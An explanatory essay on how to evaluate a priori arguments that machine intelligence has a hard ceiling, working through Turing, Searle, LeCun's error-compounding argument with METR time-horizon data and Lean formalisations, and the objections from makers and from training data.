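# How to assess a priori arguments that machine intelligence has a hard ceiling

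## What a ceiling argument claims

A ceiling argument is an argument that machines, or machines of some kind, cannot pass a stated level of ability however much people improve them. Many such arguments are a priori, meaning they rest on logic, mathematics or general principles rather than on observations of how machines perform. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have based ceiling arguments on theorems of logic, the resources computation requires, machines' lack of a body and the laws of physics.

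These arguments are about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing listed and answered objections to machine intelligence in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) took up nine, including one from theology and one from mathematical logic. He called another group arguments from disabilities. People who make them accept everything that machines already do but claim that no machine will ever do X, where X might be having a sense of humour, learning from experience or doing something really new. They usually offered no support for these claims, and Turing suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, each useful for only one narrow job. If he was right, these claims were not a priori, and a new sort of machine could overturn them.

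### Forecasts, and claims about understanding

A ceiling argument has to cover machines that nobody has built yet, whereas someone who says that progress will slow because chips, data or money will run short is making a forecast. Turing made this distinction when he proposed his test, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The question, he wrote, was "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well", not whether the computers of 1950 would.

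Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. He was wrong about the date. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, questioners at the Loebner Prize, a competition built on the test, were still identifying the machine every time in 2000. But the missed date had no bearing on what an imaginable computer could do. The same entry discusses the worry that the scattered skills of machines will never combine into general intelligence, and replies that the difficulties may undermine short-term optimism but that "never" is a long time. It also describes computers as middling Go players and full language understanding as a distant dream, which shows how quickly a list of current failures goes out of date.

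An argument that some ability would take more computation than anyone could ever assemble counts as a ceiling argument, even though a machine with that ability is logically possible. Jack Copeland's introduction to Turing's paper quotes a 1952 discussion in which the mathematician Max Newman said he could write a program in an hour or two to analyse every possible game of chess, if nobody minded its running for thousands of millions of years. Turing answered that the real technical difficulty lay in the time factor.

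Claims about consciousness and understanding are separate from ceiling arguments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes arguments from behavioural disabilities, which any competent observer could in principle check, from arguments about private experience, which no outside observer could check. Searle (1980), in *The Chinese Room*, imagined himself following rules for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's, although he understood no Chinese. His conclusion denies understanding but sets no limit on performance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he also accepted that some machines can think, since he took brains to be machines.

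### Machines, training and theorems

An algorithm is a procedure that someone could carry out by following fixed rules, without using judgement. Turing explained the digital computer by comparing it with the human clerks, then called computers, who did calculations with a book of rules and a supply of paper. The machine's store replaces both the book and the paper, and its program is the set of rules. The same machine can do a different job if its program is changed. Given enough storage and speed, one such machine can imitate any other that moves in definite steps. A limit on what algorithms can do therefore applies to every digital computer, whereas a limit on speed or storage may last only until someone builds a better one.

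Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their rules by hand. Most of these systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the connection strengths slightly to reduce the error. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Developers then usually train it further, for instance on problems whose answers they can check. An agent is a system, now often a language model with some added software, that chooses an action such as running a program, receives the result, and chooses again. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules.

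Several ceiling arguments rely on theorems. A theorem normally has the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows", and where a condition fails, the proof no longer supports the conclusion. For example, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees on a flat surface. On a globe, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. This does not contradict Euclid's theorem, which applies only to flat surfaces. Turing's theorem about questions that a computer cannot answer concerns yes-or-no questions put to an idealised machine with unlimited storage. Applying it to a real machine, or to a question like what one thinks of Picasso (his example), requires further argument.

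By December 2026 AI systems routinely hold conversations, write programs and pass professional examinations, and have begun to settle famous problems in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that he had found it working with Claude, the company's language model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). How much credit the machine deserves is open to question. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises press coverage that contrasted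 Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the hundreds of results that a rival company, OpenAI, had released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Machines remain weak at some tasks that people do without effort. In February, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) named two of these, reliably reading everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity.

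### Four claims that people run together

"There is a limit to machine intelligence" can mean at least four things.

- Some limit exists. Example: no finite being could achieve every possible goal in every possible environment.
- The limit lies at or below human level. Example: human mathematicians can know the truth of statements that no machine could ever prove.
- The limit lies just above human level. Example: the best human experts already do nearly as well as the available information allows, so a better mind would gain little.
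- The limit binds one kind of machine only. Example: neural networks cannot, in principle, build up the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words.

Almost anyone can accept that some limit exists. Chilson and Schwitzgebel state the example above in only half a sentence, because little depends on it. The example applies to people too, whose plans would fail quickly in the deep sea or at the centre of a star. A proof that a limit exists doesn't show where it lies, so it is a mistake to conclude from the proof alone that the limit is near the human level. That conclusion needs a further premise about where humans stand in relation to the limit, which is often left unstated.

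A ceiling argument can also confuse "every machine fails on some question" with "there is some question on which every machine fails". In symbols, with $F(M,q)$ for "machine $M$ fails on question $q$", the first is $\forall M\,\exists q\,F(M,q)$ and the second is $\exists q\,\forall M\,F(M,q)$. The first does not imply the second, just as it is true that every number has a larger one but false that one number is larger than all the others. A question that one machine fails on may be easy for another, as Turing noted about his own theorem, so a proof that every machine fails on some question does not show that any single question is beyond all machines.

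The claim that the limit lies at or below human level is the boldest of the four, and the example about mathematicians is its best-known form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits it to J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who built on Kurt Gödel's work in logic. The argument needs both a proof that machines face some barrier and a reason to think that people do not.

Whether a limit could lie just above human level depends on headroom, the distance between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because a careful child can already play without ever losing. Multiplying hundred-digit numbers has an enormous amount, because a pocket computer does it far better than anyone can in their head. A limit just above human level is therefore easy to believe in for particular tasks and much harder to believe in for all of them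 together, and anyone who claims there is one ought to say which tasks they mean. It also matters whether speed counts. If it does, a machine that reasons no better than a good lawyer but reads ten thousand contracts in a morning is far beyond human level rather than at it.

The example about neural networks comes from the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued for it in 1988. Fodor had argued in 1975 that the rival design, programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, could not acquire new concepts. Together, the two arguments seem to rule out both main approaches to AI. But each applies only to its own design, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a hybrid might escape both. Language models are neural networks, and they cope well with sentences that nobody has written before. A defender of the 1988 argument can reply that they do so without real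 syntactic structure inside. That may be true, but the argument is then about the machine's internal structure and no longer sets a ceiling on what the machine can do.

### More intelligent at what?

Anyone who speaks of a "level" of intelligence assumes that minds can be ranked in a single order, from less intelligent to more. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this the linear model and reject it. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system can do well with some of the many possible goals and environments and badly with others, so intelligence on this definition is "massively multidimensional". Reducing it to one number would require sorting all tasks into types, weighting each type, scoring the system on each, and combining the scores. They argue that no choice of types and weights is better founded than its rivals. One model might score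 a system at 3.56, and another, about as plausible, would give a very different figure.

Which of two systems ranks higher overall can depend on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose that system A scores 9 at proving theorems and 3 at folding laundry, while system B scores 5 and 6. The simplest way to combine scores $s_i$ with weights $w_i$ is the sum $S=\sum_i w_i s_i$. With equal weights of 0.5, A gets 6 and B gets 5.5. With weights of 0.3 for theorems and 0.7 for laundry, A gets 4.8 and B gets 5.7, so the ranking reverses even though neither system has changed. One system comes out ahead under every set of positive weights only if it does at least as well as the other on each task and better on at least one.

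The sentence "machines cannot become more intelligent than humans" therefore has several readings. If it means that no machine can beat people at anything, it is false, because calculators already beat people at arithmetic. If it means that no machine can beat people at everything, it stays true as long as people remain better at one task, even if machines overtake them at all the others, so it is hardly worth defending. If it refers to a weighted total of performance across tasks, its truth depends on the weights. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This comes close to winning on every task and so mostly avoids the problem, although deciding which domains are "of interest" is still a way of weighting them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such an all-rounder is much less likely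 than what they call strange intelligence, which combines superhuman strengths and surprising gaps in one system.

An obvious reply is that a single number loses little if abilities rise and fall together. IQ tests rely on the fact that many abilities do so in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that abilities correlate poorly across species, and that a language model can score above the human average on an IQ test without having the broad competence that such a score might suggest in a person. The disagreement depends on how closely the abilities of machines correlate, which has to be measured. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in an interview with the podcast host Steven Strogatz that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

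Ability has many dimensions, but that doesn't set a ceiling on any of them, and machines can still be compared with people one dimension at a time. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on how alien the minds of language models might be, describes approaches that compare radically non-human systems with people along dimensions such as reasoning, planning and learning. A ceiling argument can likewise name an ability and the level machines can't exceed. For example, "No machine will help to prove a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for a century" is clear enough to test. Kenneth Appel, Wolfgang Haken and John Koch refuted it in the 1970s by using a computer to prove that four colours are enough to keep neighbouring regions distinct on any flat map. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people working without a computer had failed to prove that conjecture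 for more than a hundred years.

On the many-dimensions view, a single blunder is also weaker evidence about a machine's general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice, and some critics concluded that such programs have no grasp of what they are labelling. If intelligence is a single scale, a mistake that no child would make puts the machine below the child, but if there are many scales, the mistake reveals a blind spot. Humans have blind spots too, and nobody treats our susceptibility to optical illusions as evidence that we lack general intelligence.

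## How to test a ceiling argument, step by step

The seven steps below work for ceiling arguments on any subject. Their order matters because the early steps establish what the argument means before anyone sees results that might tempt them to reinterpret it.

1. Number the premises. Include any hidden premise, meaning a claim that the argument needs but does not state. To find one, suppose that all the stated premises are true and try to imagine the conclusion being false. Whatever would rule that out belongs on the list. Critics and defenders can then at least agree on which claim they are arguing about.
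2. State which machines, which task and what level of performance the argument covers. "Computers can't do mathematics" could refer to pocket calculators or to every possible machine, and to checking proofs or discovering them. If this stays open, a defender can shrink the claim each time a machine does what it seemed to exclude.
3. If the argument cites a theorem, check that each of the theorem's conditions holds for real machines doing the task in question. People often cite a theorem by name alone, which hides its conditions.
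4. Put a human in the machine's place, or swap the task for one that machines have already mastered. If the reasoning works just as well after the swap, the argument proves too much: it would also rule out something that exists, so it must contain a mistake even if nobody has found it yet. A defender can answer by naming a relevant difference between people and machines, and that difference then joins the list of premises.
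5. Write down a prediction, and a way to measure it, before looking at results. Afterwards it is easy to decide that a success didn't count.
6. Check the record, including the failures, and note how the researchers measured and how large their margins of error are. Many ceiling arguments are older than the machines that could test them. Faulty benchmarks can mislead in either direction.
7. Choose one of five verdicts. Having to choose stops the test from ending in a remark that the argument raises important questions.

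Writing the prediction down is the easiest step to skip. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra published a guess about the longest software task that the best AI model would complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was a task that takes a human engineer 24 hours, and she thought there was only a one-in-five chance that the answer would be under about 15. The record then was about five hours. A new model soon reached an estimated 12, and in early March she conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Hers was a forecast, not a ceiling argument, but because she had published her numbers, she couldn't decide later that she had expected this all along.

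### The five verdicts

- Refuted: a premise is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, or a machine has done what the argument ruled out. Where only the reasoning fails, the conclusion may still be true for some other reason.
- True but too weak to matter: the limit is real but excludes nothing that anyone hoped or feared machines would do. That no finite being could achieve every possible goal is a limit of this sort.
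- True only of a narrower class of machines: the argument works for some machines, but its defenders apply it to more. A program that keeps no record of past events can't learn from experience, which leaves open what programs with a memory can do.
- Untested: the argument yields a clear prediction, but nobody has run the test, or the results are too uncertain to settle it.
- Makes no prediction: the argument would survive anything a machine might do. Searle's Chinese room falls here if someone offers it as a ceiling argument, since the man in the room already answers as well as a native speaker.

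When an argument has a bold reading and a cautious one, the two may seem to deserve different verdicts. The assessor should judge the reading that the argument's defenders rely on when they conclude that machines will fail.

### A worked example: errors that accumulate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a talk at Harvard in March 2024. One of his slides declared that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". An LLM is a large language model, and an autoregressive one writes a single token (a word or piece of a word), adds it to the text so far, and uses the longer text to choose the next. LeCun (2024) let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

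$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n .$$

He called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In a Twitter thread (reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*), he conceded that training can make $e$ smaller but wrote that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He thought a solution would have to make the models non-autoregressive while keeping their fluency.

If one token in a thousand goes wrong, so that $e = 0.001$, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37 per cent chance of being fully correct. For a 10,000-token answer, perhaps fifteen pages of English, the chance is about 0.005 per cent.

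Written out in full (step 1), the argument has these premises:

- P1. An autoregressive model writes its answer one token at a time.
- P2. Each token has some probability $e$ of making the answer wrong, and training can shrink $e$ but not remove it.
- P3 (hidden). The probability is the same at every token, whatever came before.
- P4 (hidden). The model never repairs an error.
- P5 (hidden). Training can't make $e$ small enough for answers of useful length to come out right.

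LeCun has acknowledged part of this. A version of the slide from a New York University seminar, quoted by PPC Land, adds "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls that LeCun told the podcast host Lex Fridman in 2024 that this was a strong assumption, and that Fridman asked whether a model might instead correct itself as it went. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and argues that the dispute is over an empirical question, whether errors are really independent and unrecoverable in trained models whose output is checked.

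The no-repair premise is also ambiguous. Suppose a model writes a wrong line, says it is wrong and goes on to the right answer. If that counts as a correct answer, the wrong line never took the output outside the set of correct answers. Leaving the set is then permanent by definition, but $e$ is only the rate of mistakes that the model never fixes, which may be far lower than the rate at which it makes them. Someone who estimates $e$ by counting all mistakes, and then treats each one as fatal, has switched definitions. Writing in sequence doesn't prevent repair. The online reply *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* explains that the model computes each new token from the text so far. That text includes the model's own mistakes, so it can read them.

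The argument's scope (step 2) is language models that write token by token, any task with a long answer, and a standard of complete correctness. "Major redesign" is vague, because it could include giving the same model a program that checks its work. LeCun's own remedy was to stop the model being autoregressive. A model with a checking program is still autoregressive, so his claim covers it.

### What the multiplication rule requires

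The theorem behind the formula (step 3) is the multiplication rule for probabilities. Let $e_t$ be the chance that token $t$ ruins the answer, given that no earlier token has. Then, with no assumption of independence at all,

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n).$$

This probability equals $(1-e)^n$ only if every $e_t$ is the same, and it shrinks exponentially if the $e_t$ stay above some fixed positive number. If the $e_t$ fall quickly enough, it need not approach zero. With $e_t = 0.1/t^2$, for example, the chance of a correct answer stays above 84 per cent however long the answer gets. The theorem doesn't determine whether the error rate falls or rises. A fall is plausible where the hard decision comes early, as when a mathematician finds the right method and the rest is routine, but a rise is also plausible because an early mistake can cause others.

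Repairing errors changes the numbers a great deal. If a share $r$ of errors are caught and fixed, $e(1-r)$ replaces $e$ in the formula. The table keeps $e$ at 0.001.

| Length in tokens | No repair | 99% of errors repaired | 99.99% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 90% |

A defender can point to the bottom row and correctly say that a fixed repair rate only postpones the collapse, but people can add checks as the work gets longer. If each check misses a tenth of the remaining errors, two checks catch 99 per cent and four catch 99.99 per cent, so a task a hundred times longer needs two more checks. This reply also has a hidden premise, that different checks miss different errors, and a model reviewing its own work may well make the same mistake twice.

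A verifier, which is a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is right, does better still. Suppose that a 10,000-token task divides into a hundred pieces and the verifier never passes a wrong piece. The model gets each 100-token piece right about 90 per cent of the time and redoes the failures, so on average it needs about 110 attempts, or 11,000 tokens. If it had to write the whole answer in one run and start again after any mistake, it would need about 22,000 complete runs. Checking each piece makes the expected number of tokens grow in proportion to the task's length instead of exponentially.

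Step 4 is to apply the argument to humans instead of machines. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. According to Anthropic's account of the theorem's history, a reviewer's question then exposed a critical gap, and Wiles spent a year trying to close it, at first alone and then with Richard Taylor. The correct proof appeared in 1995 and ran to 129 pages. People also make errors at some steady rate, and nobody could have written those pages if people couldn't repair their errors. The argument would therefore rule out long human proofs too, unless its defenders add the premise that people can revise long work and language models can't, which is then the premise to test.

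### Predictions, and a measure for each

We can derive two predictions from the formula without looking at results (step 5). First, if a model's error rate is steady, doubling the length of a task squares the model's chance of success, so a model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks should succeed 25 per cent of the time at two hours and about 6 per cent at four. We can test this by measuring how one model's success rate varies with task length. Second, if models can't repair errors, a model that makes mistakes at a noticeable rate should never produce a correct output millions of tokens long. The test is whether a reliable verifier accepts a very long output from a run with recorded mistakes.

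Steady progress by newer models would not be evidence against the formula, since LeCun accepted that training reduces $e$. The length at which success falls to 50 per cent is about $0.69/e$, so halving $e$ doubles that length. Such progress is relevant only to whether $e$ has a floor.

### METR's measurements of task length

The best-known record of the length of tasks that models can finish (step 6) comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and runs each AI agent six times on each task. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning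 and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR then fits the curve $P(t) = 1/(1+(t/h)^b)$, where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the horizon and $b$ is the steepness. Agents usually finish much faster than people, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that the agent works for eight hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, added much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On a separate set of machine-learning tasks, *WeirdML Time Horizons* put the horizon at 24 minutes for GPT-4, released in June 2023, and 38 hours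 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to human time, LeCun's $e$ fell about ninetyfold in under three years. This decline shows no sign of a floor, and without one the fifth premise has no support.

The trend in time horizons is much more certain than the horizon of any one model. METR's estimate for that same Opus 4.6 was only about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and human times in the November suite are mostly estimates too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the earlier data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times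 are systematically wrong.

None of this yet tests whether success falls with task length as the formula requires. METR's fitted curve can't settle this, because METR chose its shape in advance and it differs most from LeCun's curve on very long tasks, where data are scarcest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, provides more useful evidence by letting data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems determine how difficulty for AI relates to how long a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks many times longer were hardly any harder. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose with length.

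The other finding concerns GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in all six runs on roughly a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the runs were independent and had the odds that the formula gives, all six would agree on only about one task in twenty, not two-thirds of them. Whether GPT-5 succeeded evidently depended much more on which task it had than on how many chances it had to make a mistake. A defender can make the formula fit by letting $e$ differ from task to task, but then the obstacle is the difficulty of particular tasks, and length has little to do with it.

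### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

A harder test of the prediction about very long outputs came in August 2026, when Anthropic had its Claude model rewrite the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. Dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel for 11 days and wrote about six billion tokens. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. People occasionally suggested priorities, but they wrote no mathematics or Lean apart from the one-line statement of the goal.

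Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records mistakes throughout the run. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's claim about certain denominators was wrong, and the agent that had made the claim dropped its planned route. On the ninth day, an agent found that a statement was false, and less than three hours later the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it. On the last morning, a reviewing agent acknowledged that it had approved a false lemma. Another agent had caught the error by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued for. Lean also rejected faulty files, and the agents worked out why. After the run, two independent checkers confirmed the result.

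Even if each line were a single token, a rate of one unrepaired error per thousand tokens would make the chance of getting all 13 million lines right less than one in $10^{5600}$. To have a 50% chance without repairing errors, Claude would have needed to make fewer than one error per 19 million tokens or so.

Anthropic's first attempts failed, though, in a way LeCun might have expected. After early success, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The later run used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of which theorems depend on which, so that an agent can pick a piece, prove it and have it checked. Another group of agents used the same software and three consumer subscriptions to formalise, in three days, Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

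A sceptic can object that this was 30,000 short jobs rather than one long one. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, but its reason is that such problems are independent. These theorems built on one another, so an early false statement could have wasted all the work that depended on it. The agents also had to decide how to divide the work, and some pieces were long, including a 7,300-line proof that the platform accepted on the first try. But the division into pieces did matter, because the agents kept errors from accumulating by checking each piece before building on it. Lean can do that checking only for mathematics and programs that people have stated precisely.

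### Work that is harder to check

Agents do much worse on the ordinary work of AI companies. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's finding that its agents complete, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79 per cent of training-run checks but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such internal data to show that, at 80 per cent reliability, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's real-work horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the real-work horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google.

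Models also do poorly on METR's new tasks requiring judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task needs a very long answer, so the accumulation of errors is a poor explanation for these weaknesses. They do suggest that the no-repair premise is most likely to hold on tasks requiring judgement, because a model that can't tell a good research plan from a bad one can't know which parts to fix.

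In a later debate reported by The Decoder, LeCun granted that language models are useful and have superhuman knowledge in text form, but he still objected to autoregressive prediction and argued that the models lack a basic understanding of physical reality. This last claim is about what text can teach, and it could be true even if models never made a mistake in a long proof.

The verdict on the error-accumulation argument (step 7) is "true only of a narrower class of machines". It holds for models that make errors at a steady rate and can't repair them. "Refuted" would be too strong, because the algebra is right and the failed first attempts at Fermat show that long runs can fail without good checking. But LeCun applied the argument to autoregressive language models in general, including the kind of agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, and those agents repaired their errors. A defender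 who still wants the argument to cover such agents would have to show that the errors which survive checking accumulate at a steady rate, and say how long a task must be before they ruin it.

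## Whether a machine can exceed its makers and its training data

The oldest argument for a ceiling starts from the principle that a cause cannot give what it does not have. René Descartes used a version of it in his *Meditations* of 1641 to argue for the existence of God, holding that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. Applied to machines, the principle implies that a machine's intelligence must come from the people who made it and so can't exceed theirs. *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an essay on the writer Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, suggests that this feels right because most things people have made in their own image, such as puppets and statues, lack nearly all of their makers' abilities.

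Ada Lovelace gave the objection its best-known form. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. She may have meant this only of Babbage's engine, since she also suggested in the notes that such a machine might one day compose elaborate music. Turing thought that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to expect more.

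Someone can know how to instruct a machine without knowing what the result will be, just as a child can explain long multiplication without knowing the product of two 100-digit numbers. Turing wrote that machines often surprised him. He attributed the view that they can't to the assumption that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

In his 1948 report, Turing had already listed the objection that any intelligence in a machine only reflects its creator's. He compared this to crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. The teacher may be pleased that his methods worked, and may have roughly foreseen what the pupil would do, but he doesn't claim results he never taught. Even if the teacher deserved all the credit, the pupil would still have found something the teacher had not.

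Two years later Turing proposed to take the comparison literally by programming a machine to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's mind contained "so little mechanism" that it would be easy to program, and he expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the machine. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Developers of neural networks are in that teacher's position, since they write the training algorithm but don't choose the connection strengths it produces.

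The principle about causes also fails when we apply it to people. It would rule out human intelligence, because natural selection produced human brains but has no intelligence itself. The Technium considers the reply that intelligence was in the universe from the start and that lesser things only pass on what a greater source put into them. But machines belong to the same universe, so a defender of this reply must also explain why intelligence could reach brains through evolution but can't reach computers through engineering. The creator objection fails as an argument that no machine can exceed its makers, because its main premise is false.

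A weaker version of the argument survives, which is that people may not be intelligent enough to invent a mind greater than their own. A frog could not do it, and a chimpanzee probably couldn't either. The essay calls the evidence that people can do it "negative and bleak", with one promising sign in 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. That assessment is now badly out of date, but the idea of a threshold has a serious history.

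### Machines that build better machines

In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that a machine above a certain level of complexity can build others more complex than itself. He observed that factories seem to support the creator objection, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, but he argued that this pattern holds only below that level.

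His design had three parts. A builder assembles any machine whose description it receives, a copier duplicates descriptions, and a controller runs the builder, then the copier, and attaches the copied description to the new machine. If the machine receives a description of all three parts, it reproduces itself. The machine uses the description both as instructions to follow and as text to copy, so the description needn't contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

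Suppose someone adds a fourth device to the description. The three-part machine then builds a four-part one, which passes the extra device on to its offspring. Offspring also inherit chance changes to the description, as living things inherit mutations.

A defender can correctly point out that the parent together with its description was already as complex as the child, but complexity in this sense has little to do with ability. Newman's chess program would be short, yet it would play perfectly given enough time. The construction also leaves open who or what supplies a useful fourth device. It removes one reason to think machines can't build better machines, but it doesn't provide a method for building them.

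Turing used a similar comparison in his reply to Lovelace, likening most minds to an atomic pile too small to sustain a chain reaction. He wrote that an idea put into such a mind produces, on average, less than one idea in response. He thought a few minds were above the critical size, and asked whether a machine could be too.

The logician John Myhill gave the threshold idea a precise measure in 1964, in *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction*. He showed that there can be a machine whose descendants each prove more theorems than their parent. A simple version of the construction begins with a machine that proves whatever follows from a set of axioms $T_0$, all of them true statements about whole numbers. It builds a second machine with the same axioms and one more, the statement $\mathrm{Con}(T_0)$ that $T_0$ never leads to a contradiction. Each generation repeats the step:

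$$T_{n+1} = T_n + \mathrm{Con}(T_n).$$

Gödel proved that no consistent formal system with computable axioms and enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. If each machine in a line has all its parent's axioms plus one stating that the parent's axioms are consistent, it proves everything its parent proves and at least one thing more. Writing down the new axiom is routine, and no generation needs outside help.

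By the measure Myhill chose, each of these machines makes one more capable than itself, which the objection said a maker can't do. That holds even if, as a critic can say, the first machine and all its descendants amount to one fixed procedure whose total output was settled when somebody designed it. The improvement is slight, though, since the extra theorem may interest nobody.

### The argument from training data

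Today the objection is usually about data. A language model learns to predict human writing, and even a perfect predictor would write exactly as people do, so it seems that a model can at best match them.

The theorem that fits this argument most closely is the data-processing inequality, from information theory. Let $X$ be some facts about the world, $Y$ the texts people have written about them, and $Z$ a model trained on the texts. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $Y$ reduces one's uncertainty about $X$, on average. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

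$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

The proof takes two lines. We can split the information that $Y$ and $Z$ jointly carry about $X$ in either order:

$$I(X;Y) + I(X;Z\mid Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y\mid Z).$$

The model adds no information about $X$ for someone who already has the texts, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

The limit is real. If no surviving record bears on how many people crossed London Bridge on a certain day in 1850, no amount of computing will recover the number. For the same reason, software that sharpens a blurred photograph can only guess at details of a face the camera didn't capture.

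But the inequality sets no limit on conclusions that someone can work out from what is already known. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

$$2^{67}-1 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287.$$

The number on the left determines its factors, so anyone who had the number already had, in the sense of information theory, all the information about them. Finding them still reportedly took Cole three years of Sundays. Information theory ignores how much computation a task takes, so the inequality has no bearing on problems whose difficulty lies in working out the answer. Such problems include every open problem in mathematics that the accepted axioms settle.

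The data processing inequality applies equally to people. Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses by working through Tycho Brahe's observations, and his calculations added no information about the planets to what the observations contained. If the inequality prevented a model from getting beyond its data, it would also have prevented Kepler from making his discovery.

The argument also relies on two unstated premises that are false. The first is that the training texts contain no more than one person knows, but millions of people wrote them. The second is that text is the model's only contact with the world, which stops being true once the model can run a program or request a measurement.

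Predicting text can be harder than writing it, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023. An author can copy Cole's number and its factors from a book, but someone predicting the factors from the number alone has to work them out. Training doesn't guarantee that a model learns to do such things, but its task can be harder than anything the writers did.

### Four ways past the data

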